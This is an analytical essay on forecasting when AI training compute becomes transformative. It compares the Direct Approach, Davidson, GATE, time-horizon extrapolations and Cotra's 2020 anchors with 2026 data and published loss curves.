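Epoch AI's Direct Approach starts from the errors that language models make when they predict text. Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, assume that if an expert can't tell a model's work from a person's, the model is at least as competent as that person. They then estimate how much compute it would take to train such a model.

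The calculation needs a scaling law, a formula for how prediction error falls as models get larger and train on more text. DeepMind fitted one to the experiments behind its 2022 data rule:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

*L* is the model's loss, its average surprise per token, measured in nats (like bits, but with natural logarithms). *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that would remain however large the model, because nobody can predict exactly which word a person will write next. The other two terms make up the excess loss, which shrinks towards zero with more training.

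The excess loss also measures how easy the model is to catch. Imagine a perfect judge, who knows how likely the person and the model each are to write any given token. Every token the judge reads shifts the odds a little towards one author or the other. The average shift in the logarithm of the odds is equal to the excess loss. A judge who starts at even odds and stops at 10 to 1 therefore needs about

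tokens = ln 10 ÷ excess loss

If the excess loss halves, the judge has to read twice as much text. A human judge notices less than a perfect judge would, so Barnett and Besiroglu multiply the number of tokens by a constant called the slowdown factor.

The last step is to relate excess loss to compute. Liu (2024), in *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test*, simplifies DeepMind's law for a developer who divides compute between parameters and data in the best way:

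excess loss ≈ 1,070 ÷ *C*^0.154

where *C* is training compute in FLOP. For GPT-4, at about 2e25 FLOP, the excess loss is 0.14 nats per token. A perfect judge would identify its writing after about 17 tokens, and a judge 53 times slower would need about 900.

### One scientific paper

Epoch AI applies the method to scientific papers, because it thinks AI that could automate science would transform the economy. An average paper has 8.4 pages, or about 5,600 tokens. Epoch AI's median for the slowdown factor is 53.1. For a judge to need the whole paper to reach a decision, the excess loss has to be

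53.1 × 2.303 ÷ 5,600 ≈ 0.0218

and the training compute has to be

(1,070 ÷ 0.0218)^(1/0.154) ≈ 3e30 FLOP

Under the same scaling law, the model would have about 3.5e13 parameters and train on about 1.4e16 tokens. That is about 900 times as much text as Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B, and the method doesn't address where the text would come from.

(Epoch AI's description of its model gives *A* as 306. The value behind Liu's 1,070 is 406, which also appears in *Now THIS is forecasting*, a 2024 explainer from the research group Convergence Analysis. Using 306 would cut the answer by a little more than half.)

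The compute estimate is extremely sensitive to the length of the text and the quality of the judge. The exponent, 1/0.154, is about 6.5, so text ten times as long requires about three million times as much compute.

| Slowdown factor | One paper (FLOP) | Ten papers (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (perfect judge) | 5e41 | 1e48 |
| 10 | 1e35 | 5e41 |
| 53 | 3e30 | 9e36 |
| 290 | 5e25 | 1e32 |

Epoch AI polled its staff for the slowdown factors, and they put the 15th percentile at about 10 and the 85th at 290. For a single paper, this range alone spreads the compute requirement over more than nine orders of magnitude. Epoch AI is also unsure how much text the model has to get past the judge, and its 80% interval runs from 2,000 to 222,000 tokens. The midpoint on a logarithmic scale is about 21,000 tokens, which requires 2e34 FLOP. Together, the two inputs give the requirement a standard deviation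 of about seven orders of magnitude, compared with 4.6 for Cotra's six paths.

Liu tried to measure the slowdown factor from an online game in which people chatted for two minutes and then guessed whether they had been talking to a person or a bot. Players saw 30 to 50 tokens and guessed correctly 60% to 70% of the time. A perfect judge of GPT-4 would have learned 5 to 14 times as much from each token. With a slowdown factor in that range, the training compute required for one paper is between 2e34 and 1e37 FLOP, far more than with Epoch AI's median factor. The measurement is very rough because the game used several bots and Liu had a compute estimate only for GPT-4.

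Barnett and Besiroglu proposed a better experiment, in which volunteers would reveal a text one word at a time and stop when they were 90% sure who had written it, with rewards for speed and accuracy. The researchers could then compare how much the volunteers read with how much a perfect judge would need. Barnett and Besiroglu also suggested testing the whole method on noughts and crosses, chess and Go, where the compute used to master the game is known. Cotra's anchors are much harder to test in this way because they give no predictions for systems short of the target.

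The scaling law is uncertain too. In 2024, Epoch AI reconstructed DeepMind's data from a published graph and found that the original formula fitted the data poorly. With Epoch AI's new constants, the single-paper requirement falls from 3e30 to about 2e28 FLOP. *Now THIS is forecasting* ran both versions of the law through the full probability model and got a median requirement of 1e36 FLOP with the original constants and 1e34 FLOP with the new ones.

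### An upper bound, and how far to trust it

Barnett and Besiroglu present the result as an upper bound because a system can do a job well without doing it as a person would. A Go program can beat any human player with moves that immediately reveal it is a program. Much of the compute in the calculation is for matching how people phrase things, which has little to do with good research. AI might also transform the economy by means other than automating science.

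Epoch AI calls the bound "soft" and adjusts for it when forecasting dates. It moves each requirement two sevenths of the way towards 1e25 FLOP on a logarithmic scale, so 1e34 becomes about 3e31. It also lowers the probability of requirements near the compute of existing models, for the same reason that Cotra did. Combined with trends in spending, hardware and algorithms, the default settings give a 57% chance of transformative AI by 2030. Epoch AI describes this figure as an illustration of what extrapolation implies rather than its considered view.

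Sempere (2023), in *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, liked the approach but stressed that it forecasts an upper bound, and only if scaling laws continue to hold. Sempere also doubted that a constant slowdown factor describes human judges. They might misread some of the evidence rather than just absorb it slowly, and judges who knew they were too cautious could correct for it. A model might also write almost perfectly but occasionally make an obvious mistake, like the malformed hands in some AI-generated pictures.

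A more serious problem is that a worse judge lowers the requirement. If judges miss most of the differences between a model and a scientist, a weaker model can fool them without being any better at science. The assumption that indistinguishable work is competent is safe only for a judge who misses nothing, including invented measurements and flawed proofs. For that judge, the bound for one paper is 5e41 FLOP, higher than Cotra's median for the evolution path. Every lower figure in the table assumes that the differences the judge misses don't matter.

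Writing a paper that passes inspection is only part of research. A scientist also has to choose a question, run experiments and notice when they go wrong. Finished papers include little of this, so a model trained on them may not be able to do research even if it can write a convincing paper. A model also doesn't need that writing ability to do research, since developers can train it directly on research tasks and reward results instead of resemblance to human text.

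Liu calculates that a scaled-up GPT able to write human-like papers would cost about 200 years of world economic output, and concludes that the first AGI will almost certainly be something else. That seems a better use of the method than treating its median as a forecast, because the method estimates the cost of pure imitation, and developers have already moved away from that by adding reinforcement learning.

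### Spreading automation over a range of compute

Cotra's model has a single threshold for each path, so AI has no economic effect until a training run crosses it. Davidson replaces the threshold with a gradual rise in the share of cognitive tasks that AI can do, weighted by their economic value in 2020. The rise starts at 20%, enough to add about $10 trillion a year to world output. Davidson's best guess is that doing all the tasks takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as doing 20% of them, though anything from 10 to 100 million times seems plausible.

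The upper end comes from Cotra. If full automation needs 1e36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, AI can do 20% of tasks at 1e32 FLOP. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* interpolates between the two points. If the share of tasks rises evenly on a logarithmic scale, each tenfold increase in effective compute adds 20 percentage points, so AI can do 60% of tasks at 1e34 FLOP.

To convert this gap into years, Davidson first assumes that people fund all the growth in effective compute and AI does none of the research. Effective compute then grows by about half an order of magnitude a year, so crossing the four orders of magnitude takes eight years. A more careful model of investment, with more bottlenecks, raises the estimate to twelve years.

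Davidson then lets AI do part of the research as it becomes able to. Better AI speeds up work on algorithms and chips, and it makes the economy richer, which pays for larger training runs. These effects reduce the crossing time to about five years. When the inputs vary over their plausible ranges, the median is about three years, partly because some combinations of inputs are impossible. AI in 2023 could do less than 20% of cognitive tasks, so if full automation was only three orders of magnitude away, the gap between 20% and 100% had to be smaller than that. Excluding the impossible combinations lowers the median gap from 4 to 3.3 orders of magnitude.

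This model needs many more inputs than Cotra's, including the returns to research spending and how much the tasks AI can't do hold back the rest. Its results depend heavily on the size of the gap, and Davidson describes the evidence for that size, from machine learning and biology, as weak. The model leaves out training data and the delay between building a system and putting it to use. Davidson adjusted the final probabilities by eye to allow for such delays and for a possible sudden jump in ability.

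*GATE* also maps effective compute to a share of tasks, but in it developers can make up for a smaller training run by using more compute when the model runs. If a task requires *r* times the largest model's training compute, the model can still do it with *r*^*m* times the normal runtime compute, up to a limit. The exponent *m* determines how much extra runtime compute the substitution takes. The training requirement therefore depends on how much compute the user can devote to each answer.

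The model then divides the available compute between training and running AI systems, which it counts as "digital workers". Tasks in the modelled economy complement one another, so a shortage of human labour for tasks that aren't yet automated limits the benefit of automating others. An imaginary planner chooses how much to invest in chips, research and ordinary capital to maximise people's consumption over time. Epoch AI lists several simplifications, including a fixed set of tasks and a single measure of algorithmic progress for every scale. The experiments on small and large training runs suggest that algorithmic progress varies with scale.

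Because both models take their requirement from Cotra, neither provides independent evidence about it. Davidson's median date for full automation is 2043, ten years earlier than Cotra's date for transformative AI. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* reports that *GATE* gives 2034 with its median inputs. The dates differ because the models make different assumptions about investment, research and automation. If Cotra's requirement is a million times too high, all three forecasts are too late. (Newer figures for compute and algorithms alone bring Davidson's date forward to the late 2020s or early 2030s.)

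### Extrapolating the length of tasks

The AI Futures Project bases the requirement on trends in AI performance, which it considers better evidence than comparisons with the brain. Its December 2025 model extrapolates METR's time horizon, the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes at a set success rate. The method has four steps:

1. Estimate how the time horizon grows with effective compute.
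2. Choose the time horizon at which AI could take over all of an AI company's coding, a milestone the project calls an automated coder.
3. Find the effective compute at which the trend reaches that horizon, which becomes the requirement.
4. Simulate growth in compute, staff and automated research to find when a company reaches it.

The requirement is now measured relative to existing models. Whitfill and colleagues' measurements, described below, imply that doubling the time horizon takes about 4.6 times as much training compute if algorithms stay the same. A working year is about 250 days, so going from a one-day horizon to a one-year horizon takes about eight doublings. If the same ratio holds for all eight, a model with a one-year horizon needs roughly 200,000 times the effective compute of a model with a one-day horizon. This calculation uses nothing from biology, but someone still has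 to decide that a year is the right target.

That decision is largely guesswork. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the project's forecasters, wrote in December 2025 that he didn't know whether a one-month horizon at 80% success would be enough for an automated coder or whether it would need a horizon of a hundred years. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), he lowered his median for the required horizon from three years to one after seeing what Claude Opus 4.6 could do. At the slope above, this cuts the effective compute requirement by a factor of eleven. He also shortened his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. These and smaller changes moved his median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. His colleague Eli Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030.

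The shape of the trend matters even more. A system that can do tasks of any length has an infinite time horizon, so the project's forecasters expect each doubling to take less effort than the one before. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) says that changing the input that controls this effect could move the forecast date for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. METR's alternative model has 8 inputs instead of 33 and reaches broadly similar conclusions. It still depends heavily on the rate of algorithmic progress and on the relationship between effective compute and the automation of real work, which are METR's main uncertainties and are both hard to measure.

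The time horizon also depends on the tasks. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) estimates that the horizon at 50% success is about 20 times longer on a class of easily checked software tasks than on METR's own set. The author had expected it to be about four times longer. At one doubling every four months, a factor of 20 equals about 17 months of progress. An AI company's coding includes both kinds of work, so neither horizon is obviously the right one to extrapolate.

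In August 2026 AI Futures Project added two other ways to set the requirement, one based on the leading AI company's revenue and the other on coding uplift, which is how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it. The simple version of the uplift method assumes that the excess of uplift over 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimates that uplift is currently 2, that the excess doubles every five months and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The excess would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in spring 2028.

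Uplift is closer to what the forecasters want to predict than the time horizon is, and its target value is easier to defend. But it is harder to measure, because much of the evidence comes from engineers' own estimates of how much AI helps them. Kokotajlo's three methods gave nearly the same date, which made him a little more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence because he chose the inputs to all three himself, though the forecasters say they tried not to look at the results before choosing the inputs.

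*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, recommends that independent institutions test influential models of this kind, as happens in climate modelling. The tests would include challenging the main assumptions and comparing predictions with what happened. Forecasts based on task length are well suited to this because they provide a new prediction for every model METR tests.

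### If compute slows down

A trend in time horizon by calendar year can't show what would happen if companies stopped increasing their compute so quickly. Whitfill and colleagues try to answer this with two assumptions. The time horizon *Y* depends only on effective compute, the product of algorithmic efficiency *A* and training compute *C*. Algorithms improve at a rate that depends on the compute used for experiments, *E*, and on how hard new ideas are to find:

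*Y* = *F*(*AC*)

d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ

Here β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and λ how much extra experiments help. (*A*, *E* and β mean different things here from the scaling law above.) When compute grows steadily, algorithmic efficiency settles at a growth rate of λ/β times that of experimental compute. If training and experiments keep the same shares of total research compute, then

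growth of *Y* = *s* × (1 + λ/β) × growth of research compute

where *s* is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when training compute rises by 1% and algorithms stay the same. Both the time horizon and OpenAI's compute grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, so *s* must have been roughly constant. In this model, if compute grows half as fast, the time horizon does too.

Whitfill and colleagues used the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose members differ in size but share nearly the same algorithms, to check whether *s* is constant. A single slope for all the models explained 91% of the variation within families and benchmarks, or 95% after a correction for inefficient use of data. They estimate *s* at 0.454. With fixed algorithms, going from a one-day to a one-month horizon, a factor of about 20, would therefore take over 700 times as much training compute. At OpenAI, the time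 horizon and research compute grew at almost the same rate, so better algorithms meant that a twentyfold increase in the horizon came with only about a twentyfold increase in compute.

OpenAI's spending projections imply that its compute will grow more slowly from about 2028. If compute follows that path, a one-month horizon at 50% success would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% success, it would arrive seven years later than a simple extrapolation suggests. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown.

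The evidence for a constant slope is limited to two families, and the curve seems to flatten slightly at the top. If the flattening is real, delays are longer, with a one-week horizon arriving seven years late rather than two. A larger doubt is whether only compute limits algorithmic research. Adding human researchers to the model makes little difference, since halving compute growth then slows growth in the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. But the model excludes by assumption the case in which AI researchers keep improving algorithms rapidly on a fixed stock of chips. The AI Futures Project allows for that case, so the two forecasts differ most if compute slows after AI has begun to do much of the research.

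### What replaces the fixed requirement

The Direct Approach still produces a fixed requirement, but derives it from the length of a text and the skill of a judge. Davidson and *GATE* turn the requirement into a curve, with Cotra's figure at the top. The AI Futures Project chooses a level of ability and uses recent progress to calculate the effective compute needed to reach it, so the requirement changes whenever new models change the trend. Whitfill and colleagues need only the relation between two growth rates, not a requirement in FLOP.

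Because the extrapolation starts from what recent models can do, an error in estimating the progress made since 2020 doesn't carry over into the requirement. But the target is narrower. An automated coder is a system for writing software, and a forecast of when one will arrive is little help in estimating how much compute AI needs to transform the rest of the economy.

| Method | Target | Central figure | Algorithm year | Dependence on the biological estimate |
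|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct Approach (Barnett and Besiroglu) | Scientific writing that experts can't tell from a person's | 3e30 FLOP for one paper; median upper bound of 1e34 to 1e36 in the full model | 2023 | None |
| Davidson | All cognitive tasks | 1e36 FLOP, with 20% of tasks at about 1e32 | 2020 | Uses Cotra's distribution |
| *GATE* | All labour tasks | 1e36.5 FLOP | 2020, for the figure taken from Cotra | Takes its central value and range from Cotra |
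| AI Futures Project, early 2026 | Automated coder | One-year time horizon at 80% success (Kokotajlo); medians of mid-2028 and mid-2030 | Measured from recent models | None |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Any chosen time horizon | One-month horizon at 50% success in 2033 | None fixed; algorithms improve with compute | None |

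## Checking the 2020 projections against the models of 2026

Cotra's forecast included growth rates for spending, hardware prices and algorithms, and we can now compare each with about six years of data. Scott Alexander did this in his February 2026 review for Astral Codex Ten, using figures, mostly from Epoch AI, that John Crox had collected in 2025 to update Davidson's model. Alexander concluded that Cotra and Davidson had been close on spending and prices but badly wrong about algorithms.

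### Growth, input by input

| Input | Cotra's assumption in 2020 | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest training run | 3.2× a year until 2025, then about 1.4× | about 2.6× a year |
| Operations per dollar | 1.3× a year | 1.35× to 1.6× a year |
| Length of the run | part of spending | longer runs, a separate factor in Alexander's comparison |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.2× to 1.4× a year | about 3× a year |

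The 3.2× follows from Cotra's other figures. At her price for compute, GPT-3 would have cost about $3 million, and she expected the largest run of 2025 to cost $1 billion. Her 2025 figure was somewhat high, since Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5, a model from early 2025, cost about $400 million.

Alexander thinks Cotra and Davidson overlooked the length of training runs. Whether they did depends on what "spending" means. In his comparison, spending is the money companies put into chips and data centres, so using the same chips for longer gives extra compute. In Cotra's model, spending is the price of one run, which already rises with the run's length, so adding length separately would count it twice.

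Crox puts the observed growth of effective compute at 12× a year, compared with an assumed 2.5×, while Alexander puts it at 10.7×, compared with an assumed 3.6×. Both observed totals use 3× for algorithms and differ only in physical compute, which is about 4× for Crox and 3.6× for Alexander.

The assumed totals differ more. Crox's 2.5× comes from the starting settings of Davidson's interactive model, in which training compute grows about 1.9× a year and algorithms improve about 1.25×, with a little extra from better hardware. Alexander's 3.6× is a single figure for Cotra and Davidson together. Cotra's inputs imply growth of about 5.4× a year up to 2025 and 2.4× afterwards, which averages 3.6× over the 2020s. The match with Alexander's figure may be a coincidence, but either 2.5× or 3.6× could describe her model, depending on the years one includes.

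By Cotra's figures, the largest training run of 2026 would cost $1.4 billion and use about 7e26 FLOP. According to Kaplan, most of the Claude models released this year used less than 1e26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. If 1e26 is typical of the best models, training compute has grown only 2.6× a year since GPT-3, and Cotra overestimated physical compute. Other companies' largest runs may well be bigger. Even so, the case that she was too cautious about the past six years depends almost entirely on progress in algorithms.

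Cotra's error there came partly from the study of image classifiers, which had measured 1.7× a year, and partly from her lowering that figure to about 1.3×. On a logarithmic scale, her adjustment accounts for just under a third of the gap between 1.3× and 3×. The study accounts for the rest, so her estimate would still have been far too low if she had used 1.7×.

### The ceilings

A faster rate of algorithmic progress wouldn't have fixed the forecast by itself, because Cotra also limited how much each path could improve by 2100. At 3× a year, algorithms have become slightly more than a thousand times as efficient since her July 2020 report. The medium-horizon and genome paths have therefore already used up the three orders of magnitude she allowed them for the whole century, and the lifetime and short-horizon paths reached their limit of two orders of magnitude in 2024. At 6× a year, the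 long-horizon path would have reached its limit of four in 2025, and the evolution path would be reaching its limit of five about now.

With Cotra's halving time of two years, the medium path's median stops falling in 2040 at 3e31 FLOP, and on her figures for prices and spending, a run of that size becomes affordable in about 2044. If she had assumed that the median fell 3× a year and kept the ceiling, it would have reached 3e31 FLOP in 2026, but developers still couldn't have afforded the run until about 2044.

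Anyone who reruns her model with the observed rate therefore has to raise or remove the ceilings, and nobody has measured where they should be.

### The six medians in 2026

To compare existing models with the path medians, we have to express both in terms of the same year's algorithms. Below, we multiply the compute of a 1e26 FLOP run in 2026 by the gain in efficiency since 2020. The result is the compute that an equally good model would have needed with 2020 algorithms.

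- At Cotra's fastest rate, a halving every two years, it is 1e26 × 2³, or 8e26 FLOP.
- At 3× a year, the usual estimate from text prediction, it is 1e26 × 3⁶, or about 7e28 FLOP.
- At 6× a year, the estimate from many benchmarks combined, it is 1e26 × 6⁶, or about 5e30 FLOP.

The same calculation also works the other way round, by lowering each median to its 2026 value. The table ignores the ceilings.

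| Path | Median with 2020 algorithms | 2026, Cotra's rates | 2026, 3× a year | 2026, 6× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 1e28 | 3e27 | 1e25 | 2e23 |
| Short horizon | 1e31 | 3e30 | 1e28 | 2e26 |
| Genome | 3e33 | 8e32 | 4e30 | 6e28 |
| Medium horizon | 3e34 | 4e33 | 4e31 | 6e29 |
| Long horizon | 1e38 | 1e37 | 1e35 | 2e33 |
| Evolution | 1e41 | 1e40 | 1e38 | 2e36 |

If the medians fall at Cotra's rates, a training run of 1e26 FLOP is below all of them. If they fall 3× a year, the run is about seven times the lifetime median and less than a hundredth of the short-horizon median. If they fall 6× a year, the run is about half the short-horizon median, and the lifetime median is below the compute used to train GPT-3. The medium-horizon median is still about 400,000 times the run's compute at 3× a year, or 6,000 times at 6×.

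These comparisons are rough. The 1e26 FLOP figure is an upper limit for most of one company's models, and a run ten times larger would exceed the short-horizon median at the rate of 6× a year. Both rates come from data that end before 2026. They also include some improvements that Cotra's definition already allows for, since it gives experts with that much compute in 2020 a few years to experiment. In the small models that Patel and Han trained, the gains between 2019 and 2025 were 12× from better data and 3.7× from better model design. Even if these gains multiply fully, they total only about 44×, which would make today's run equivalent to 4.4e27 FLOP, still below the lifetime median.

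### New dates

When Crox put Epoch AI's growth rates into Davidson's model, the date for full automation moved from 2040 to late 2034. He also lowered the compute requirement from 1e36 FLOP to 2e32 with 2022 algorithms, because he judged that the systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. With both changes the date was late 2028, and the average over his scenarios was 2030. Alexander reports that Epoch AI's numbers give a date of about 2030 for AGI, and he takes this as a sign that Cotra's method was sound apart from compute growth and algorithmic progress. But the 2.5% estimate matters about as much as the growth rates, and Crox admits that it is hard to ground in data.

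We can do a similar check on Cotra's combined median of 1e35 FLOP, again without ceilings. Starting from 7e28 in 2026, effective compute has to grow by another factor of 1.4 million, which at 10.7× a year takes until 2032. The physical run would then be about 2e29 FLOP and cost about $8 billion at Cotra's revised prices, so money isn't an obvious obstacle. If algorithms improve at 6× a year instead, the date is about 2029.

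If effective compute grew only 2.4× a year from now on, as Cotra assumed for the years after 2025, the same starting point would lead to 2042. So of the twenty years between her 2052 and the new 2032, about ten come from replacing her projections to date with actual figures and removing the ceilings, and the other ten come from assuming that recent growth will continue.

In 2022, Cotra moved her median to 2040 and raised her probability by 2036 to 35%, about twice the figure from her model. Her main reason was that she now required less of the AI. She thought it would be enough for AI to automate most of the work of AI research, since the faster research would soon produce systems that could do everything else. Such a model could be smaller, and it might not need to learn unfamiliar skills efficiently. That need had been her main reason for expecting long training examples. She also gave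 substantial weight to a version of the short-horizon path that needs less compute, nearly all of it for scaling a language model up to roughly the size of a brain.

Cotra's list included faster algorithmic progress only indirectly, through the argument that growing investment would speed up research. She and Alexander therefore explain the late forecast differently. She mostly lowered her requirements for what the system has to be able to do, while he mostly blames a growth rate. Both could be right, but the growth rate can be measured, while the requirements are a matter of judgement.

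By 2026 she expected much faster progress. In January she gave a 10% chance that AI would automate nearly all AI research and development by the end of the year, and a 5% chance of AI that outperforms the top human experts. About a month later, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, on Planned Obsolescence, that her forecasts for software engineering already felt "much too conservative". Her 2020 model had given only an 8% chance of transformative AI by 2030, though transformative AI is a harder target.

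A reader of Astral Codex Ten suggested a less flattering explanation for the original date. If Cotra had estimated algorithmic progress correctly, she might have adjusted another input until the answer sounded reasonable again. Nobody can test this, but many of the model's inputs were judgements she could have adjusted, including the factor of ten between the brain and a neural network and all the path weights. In 2022, Cotra acknowledged a related pressure when she wrote that a large change of mind would make people doubt that she had been reasonable before.

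### Task length and horizon length

Alexander also argues that METR's measurements rule out the short-horizon path, which assumes that a horizon of seconds is enough for AGI. AI systems can already do most tasks that take a person seconds, and a growing number that take hours, but they aren't AGI.

METR's time horizon and Cotra's effective horizon length are different quantities. METR's time horizon measures what a trained model can do. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) gives the example of Claude Opus 4.5, which has a time horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes at 50% success. That is how long a human expert would need for the task, and the model itself may take minutes. Cotra's effective horizon length is a term in estimating the compute needed to train a model, as in the simplified formula that *A concern about the evolutionary anchor of Ajeya Cotra's* quotes.

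If the two were the same, Opus 4.5 would belong on the medium-horizon path, where each training example lasts between 17 minutes and 1.7 weeks. But most of its training examples, like those of other language models, were predictions of a single token.

The short-horizon path predicts that a brain-sized network trained on examples of seconds to minutes would be transformative after about 1e31 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. To refute this, somebody would have to train a model with considerably more compute than that and find that it wasn't transformative. At 3× a year, the models of 2026 have had less than a hundredth of the median amount. A model that learns mostly from very short examples and can then do work that takes an expert hours is, if anything, evidence for the path.

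Alexander's case against the long-horizon path has the same flaw. He points out that most human projects take less than a year or can be divided into parts that do. Cotra expected long examples because she thought a model might need them to become a good learner, which has little to do with how long projects take. A person, for example, can need years of experience to become good at week-long projects.

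Time horizons are still useful for forecasting as a measure of ability. *METR Time Horizons* reports that the horizon of recent models doubles about every 3.5 months (about 10× a year), compared with every 7 months in METR's original estimate. The AI Futures Project's method, described in *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), can use them because it compares models' abilities and doesn't depend on the length of their training examples.

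### What today's abilities say about each path

The world economy isn't growing ten times faster, so the compute used so far has apparently not been enough. This counts against each path to the extent that the path made success by now likely. The table below uses the same bell curves as before, with a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude, but removes the part of each curve below today's effective compute and scales the remaining weights back up to 100%.

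| Path | Weight in 2020 | Share ruled out (3× / 6× a year) | New weight (3× / 6× a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5% | 61% / 81% | 2% / 1% |
| Short horizon | 20% | 24% / 46% | 17% / 13% |
| Genome | 10% | 6% / 17% | 10% / 10% |
| Medium horizon | 30% | 3% / 10% | 32% / 33% |
| Long horizon | 15% | under 1% / 1% | 17% / 18% |
| Evolution | 10% | none | 11% / 12% |
| None of these | 10% | none | 11% / 12% |

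Only the lifetime path is seriously in doubt, and Cotra never gave it much weight. The table probably overstates the case against the paths that need less compute, because a sufficiently capable model might already exist but not have had time to change the economy. Companies would first have to build it into their work and run many copies of it.

The table also leaves out what the models can do, which, unlike the table's figures, suggests that the medium path's median is too high. Models trained with the equivalent of 7e28 FLOP can do hours of expert programming, and one of OpenAI's has produced groundbreaking results in mathematics. If the medium path's median is right, learning whatever these models still lack would take 400,000 times as much compute as everything they have learned so far. That seems too much, though it could be true of the ability to learn a job over several months, which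 METR's tasks don't test.

This impression is hard to turn into new weights because Cotra's framework makes almost no predictions about systems short of the target. She acknowledged this in 2022, when she wondered how good a mouse would be at programming if people had bred mice for it over millennia. The paths don't specify what a model should be able to do with a millionth of the required compute, so no ability short of the target can strictly contradict any of them.

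Some observations would still help to decide between the paths. The medium- and long-horizon paths become more likely if models keep improving at long tasks they have practised but stay poor at learning unfamiliar work over weeks, however much they train on short tasks. The short-horizon path becomes more likely if models learn to pick up unfamiliar work without training on many long examples. Present models can't test the genome path, since none resembles a network with 750 million parameters that uses as much computation as a brain. The evolution path matters only if the others fail.

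For now, the short-horizon path should get more weight than the 13% to 17% in the table, and probably more than Cotra's original 20%. Its compute requirement is still mostly untested, but models trained largely the way it describes have turned out far more capable than she expected in 2020.

### The published loss curves

Converting compute at a constant 3× or 6× a year assumes that progress has been smooth. Alexander thinks it mostly has. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, had objected in 2021 that some change of paradigm would make Cotra's calculation irrelevant, and Alexander sees no sign of one so far. He counts only two kinks in the history of AI, one around 2010 in the size of training runs and one around 2024 in time horizons. (He gives Yudkowsky credit for a different argument, that AI would arrive before 2050 either because deep learning paid off quickly or because researchers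 found something better.)

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining loss of the company's models. This loss, which OpenAI calls log-perplexity, is the same average surprise per token that the Direct Approach uses. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that developers should use it to compare models and to agree on common safety limits.

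According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began to produce the mathematical results. Because the loss is a logarithm, these values correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct token.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's loss data for 13 models tested on text from the company's own codebase. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. The break comes in the same month as Alexander's review.

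The break has several possible explanations, some of which make it less dramatic. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that when it solved the problem in early 2026, it could apply two years of accumulated research and unused computing capacity at once. If so, the steep part is mostly catching up, and a line through the whole period would be a better guide to the long-run rate.

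The measurement could also be at fault. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) mentions a concern that the figures may not correct for a change in how OpenAI's models split text into tokens. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact, and OpenAI concedes that it had little held-out text to test on. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the break.

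The rate of improvement in measured ability changed at other times. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the change in its own index to April 2024, when the best score's growth rate rose by 90%. Growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40% that October. Both changes roughly coincide with the arrival of reasoning models, while OpenAI's pretraining loss was hardly changing. Of the measures Epoch AI examined, only an index based on WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration. WeirdML V2 is a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, and perhaps the index didn't accelerate because developers hadn't aimed their reinforcement learning at that kind of work.

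Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, describes METR's tentative explanation for why the loss curve breaks in 2026 but the ability indices don't. METR suggests that models differ in how much they gain from producing more tokens before they answer, which the loss doesn't capture.

A smooth industry trend can hide jumps by individual companies. In a late-2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist splits Epoch AI's index by company and finds that OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Each company sped up once, perhaps for the same reason, and the overall frontier followed whichever was ahead. A forecaster who mistook this for two successive doublings of the industry's pace would predict growth twice as fast as either company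 has achieved.

Anthropic answered OpenAI's loss curve with its own in December, and it also slopes downwards. But oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) summarises three drawbacks that Kaplan sees in using loss as a limit. Loss doesn't capture what a model gains from reinforcement learning. Developers can shift it by changing the training mix or the test format. A limit on loss would also encourage developers to use more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. Each company measures loss on its own code, so outsiders can compare the slopes of the two curves but not their levels.

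For checking a compute forecast, the most important drawback of pretraining loss is that it leaves out reinforcement learning. GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of ability. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have almost equal losses, but score 130, 133 and 140. A forecaster who looked only at OpenAI's pretraining loss from 2023 to late 2025 would have thought that progress had nearly stopped.

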